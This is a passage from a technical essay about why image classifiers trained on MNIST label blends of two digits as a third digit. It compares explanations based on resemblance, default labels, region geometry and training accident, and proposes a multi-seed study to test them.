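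If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. If 8 leads 2 by eight logits on the blend, as in network D, a tenfold weight won't close the gap even if the whole lead is a bias. The experimenter should therefore raise the weight until the label of the black image changes before comparing the blends. Even then, the default for black images may differ from the default for faint, crossed strokes.

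### Adding a "none of these" class

An eleventh class lets the network reject the blend, but the experimenter has to choose training examples for it. The extra class that Li and colleagues tried worked only for objects resembling its examples, so a network that has learned to reject letters and clothing could still report 8 for a blend. Including blends among the examples would teach the network the response that the experiment is meant to test, as mixup training also does.

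The reward scheme of Kang and colleagues avoids this choice, because its network learns to abstain without any examples of "none". As a benchmark, they took a standard classifier, corrected its probabilities using the unfamiliar images themselves, and applied the best possible rule for abstaining. On unfamiliar images, the reward-trained network got a much higher reward than an ordinary classifier and came fairly close to the benchmark, so it abstained roughly when it should have.

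Abstaining still doesn't prove that an image contains no evidence. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%. At the midpoint of network D, the probability of 8 is 79%, so it is best to abstain. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 96%, which makes it best to answer 8. A blend that looked 70% like an 8 to everyone would also lead to abstention. The experimenter should compare the predicted reward for 8 on the blend with its value on black images, noise and ambiguous real digits.

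### Is region shape an explanation at all?

All of these interventions move the boundaries of the decision regions, whichever explanation is right. It is therefore unclear whether "the shape of the regions" is a separate explanation or only a description of the effects of resemblance and defaults.

The argument for treating the regions as a description is that they meet where the two highest logits tie, which is also how *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) defines a boundary. The logits therefore fully determine the regions, and nobody can move a boundary without changing the logits.

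The width of a region follows from the logits as well. *Neural Expansion* proves that the distance from an image to a change of label in a given direction is at least

(g − δ) / s

where g is the lead of the top logit over the runner-up, s measures how fast the logits change in that direction, and δ allows for the bends in the logits. A wide stretch labelled 8 therefore means that 8 has a large lead, or that the logits change slowly there. Either could come from strong features of an 8 or from a large bias.

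In the example with four classes, saying that the path crossed a corner of the region around (1, 1) is the same as saying that (1, 1) was the nearest centre.

An accident of training can be a real rival to the other explanations, because the regions depend on how the network was trained. Suppose two networks have the same accuracy and the same default, but only one reports 8 on a certain blend. Neither the image nor the default can explain the difference. The networks differ because they started from different random weights and training left their boundaries in slightly different places.

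*Neural Expansion* also tries to manipulate the regions directly. In one experiment, the training loss penalized the network unless it confidently misclassified digits with a small random disturbance added. The share of same-digit lines that kept their label fell from 78% to 61%, and accuracy on MNIST test images fell from 87.4% to 75.2%. The opposite penalty, which encouraged correct answers on disturbed digits, raised accuracy to 89.0%. The paper interprets these results as evidence that region width affects accuracy.

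This is the best experimental evidence that geometry is a cause, but the penalty changes the regions only by changing the network's weights, which also changes its features and biases. It also trains the network to get slightly altered digits wrong, so more errors on new digits are unsurprising under any explanation. The experiment is more useful as a tool, because the penalty that widens regions uses no blends. An experimenter could apply it and see whether third digits become rarer without having taught the network how to label blends.

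Region shape in general is a description that both of the other explanations must fit, but the narrower claim that a third digit is an accident of training can compete with them, because it predicts that the digit should often change or vanish when the network is retrained. It would be clearer to call this claim the accident explanation.

Replacing "geometry" with "accident" leaves out a case. A third digit could recur in every retrained copy, particularly of a very wide network, even if it isn't a default and the blend doesn't look like that digit to anyone. The blend might resemble an 8 in the networks' features but not to human eyes, so an experiment has to measure the two kinds of resemblance separately.

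### A feasible study

No published study seems to have combined these tests on blends of two digits. *Neural Expansion* comes closest, with straight paths, sideways steps, several seeds and changes to training. But it mostly follows lines between images of the same digit, and it doesn't examine which third digit appears or collect human labels.

A study of third digits could train two small designs with 20 seeds each, giving 40 networks. One is a fully connected network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. The other is the network that Kang and colleagues used for MNIST, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A logistic regression would serve as a check on the method, since the parents' logits must predict all of its labels.

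Each path would blend the pixels of two images. Ten digits form 45 pairs, and using 90 image pairs for each gives 4,050 paths. If no image appears twice, each digit needs 810 images. Using more than 90 image pairs would be difficult because the MNIST test set has only 892 5s, according to Geng and colleagues. All 40 networks should label both images in each pair correctly. The experimenters can use training images to settle details such as thresholds and keep the test images for the final measurements.

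Checking 101 positions on every path in every network means classifying about 16 million small images, which is a modest job for one graphics card. We would count a stricter form of the "miss" that Zhang and colleagues counted, requiring a third digit to hold over at least a twentieth of the path and sampling that stretch more finely. If a tenth of all paths have such a stretch, we could estimate the overall share to within about one percentage point from the 4,050 paths, but a single pair of digits has only 90 paths, so we could estimate that pair's share only to within about six points.

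The first analysis, before the main tests, would use only the parents' logits. It would count how many third digits linear interpolation between those logits predicts, and how many require nonlinearity in the hidden layers.

**Retraining.** The measure for each path is how many of the 20 networks of one design report the same third digit. The control shuffles the paths within each pair of digits, separately for each network, which preserves how often the network reports each third digit for that pair but removes the link to particular images. If at least 16 of the 20 networks agree on a path in both designs, and agreement this high is far rarer after shuffling, the accident explanation fails for that path. If agreement is no higher than after shuffling, the particular images don't matter, which is evidence against the resemblance explanation.

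If third digits come from a network's default label, they should match its own default more often than those of other networks. To test this, experimenters can record the label each network gives a black image and the last label it gives each parent as the parent fades to black. They can then count how often the network's third digits match its own default and how often they match the defaults of the other 19 networks. If a network's own default made no difference, we would expect it to match better in about half of the 20 networks, and in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A default explanation fails if networks' own defaults match no better than those of other networks and the third digits remain when the blends are brightened. If all 20 networks have the same default, this comparison can't test the explanation, and the experimenters would need the networks with altered class weights,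 whose defaults differ by design.

**Human labels.** This experiment would compare 200 blends, chosen at random from those on which most networks report a third digit, with 200 controls. Each control would be a blend of the same two digits at the same t that kept a parent's label. If 80 people each judge 100 blends, every blend gets 20 judgements. People would rate all ten digits separately for each blend, which avoids most of the problems with forced choices. If at least half the viewers see the third digit in 30% of the first group and in 15% of the controls, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance with groups of this size. If the groups hardly differ, the blends don't resemble the third digit to people.

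**Hidden features.** This experiment suppresses the units that support the third digit in five networks of each design, then compares the fall in that digit's lead with the fall after suppressing matched random units. If neither this test nor the human ratings show a difference, the resemblance explanation fails for both the network and people. If suppression has a large effect but people don't see the digit, the network is responding to features that the input shares with real examples of the digit and that people ignore.

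Three more sets of ten networks would test the training changes described above: one set trained without the most common third digit, one with extra weight on an unrelated digit, and one with rewards and an option to abstain. Each network should start from a seed already used for an ordinary network, so that the two can be compared. Training ten more ordinary networks with new seeds would show how much the labels change without any intervention.

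Paths made with an image generator are better left for a second study. The generator might itself produce images of the third digit, so people would have to judge every stretch where that could have happened.

Different paths may have different explanations. For example, most people might also see an 8 between a 1 and a 5, while the third digit between a 5 and a 7 might vary with each network's default. The study should therefore report how many third digits pass or fail each test, by pair of digits and by network. A third digit would need another explanation if it recurs in every copy, matches no default, appears in images that people don't recognise as any digit, and persists when its features are suppressed. It may, for instance, have ranked second on both parents and won at the midpoint because each parent's strokes lower the score of the other's digit.
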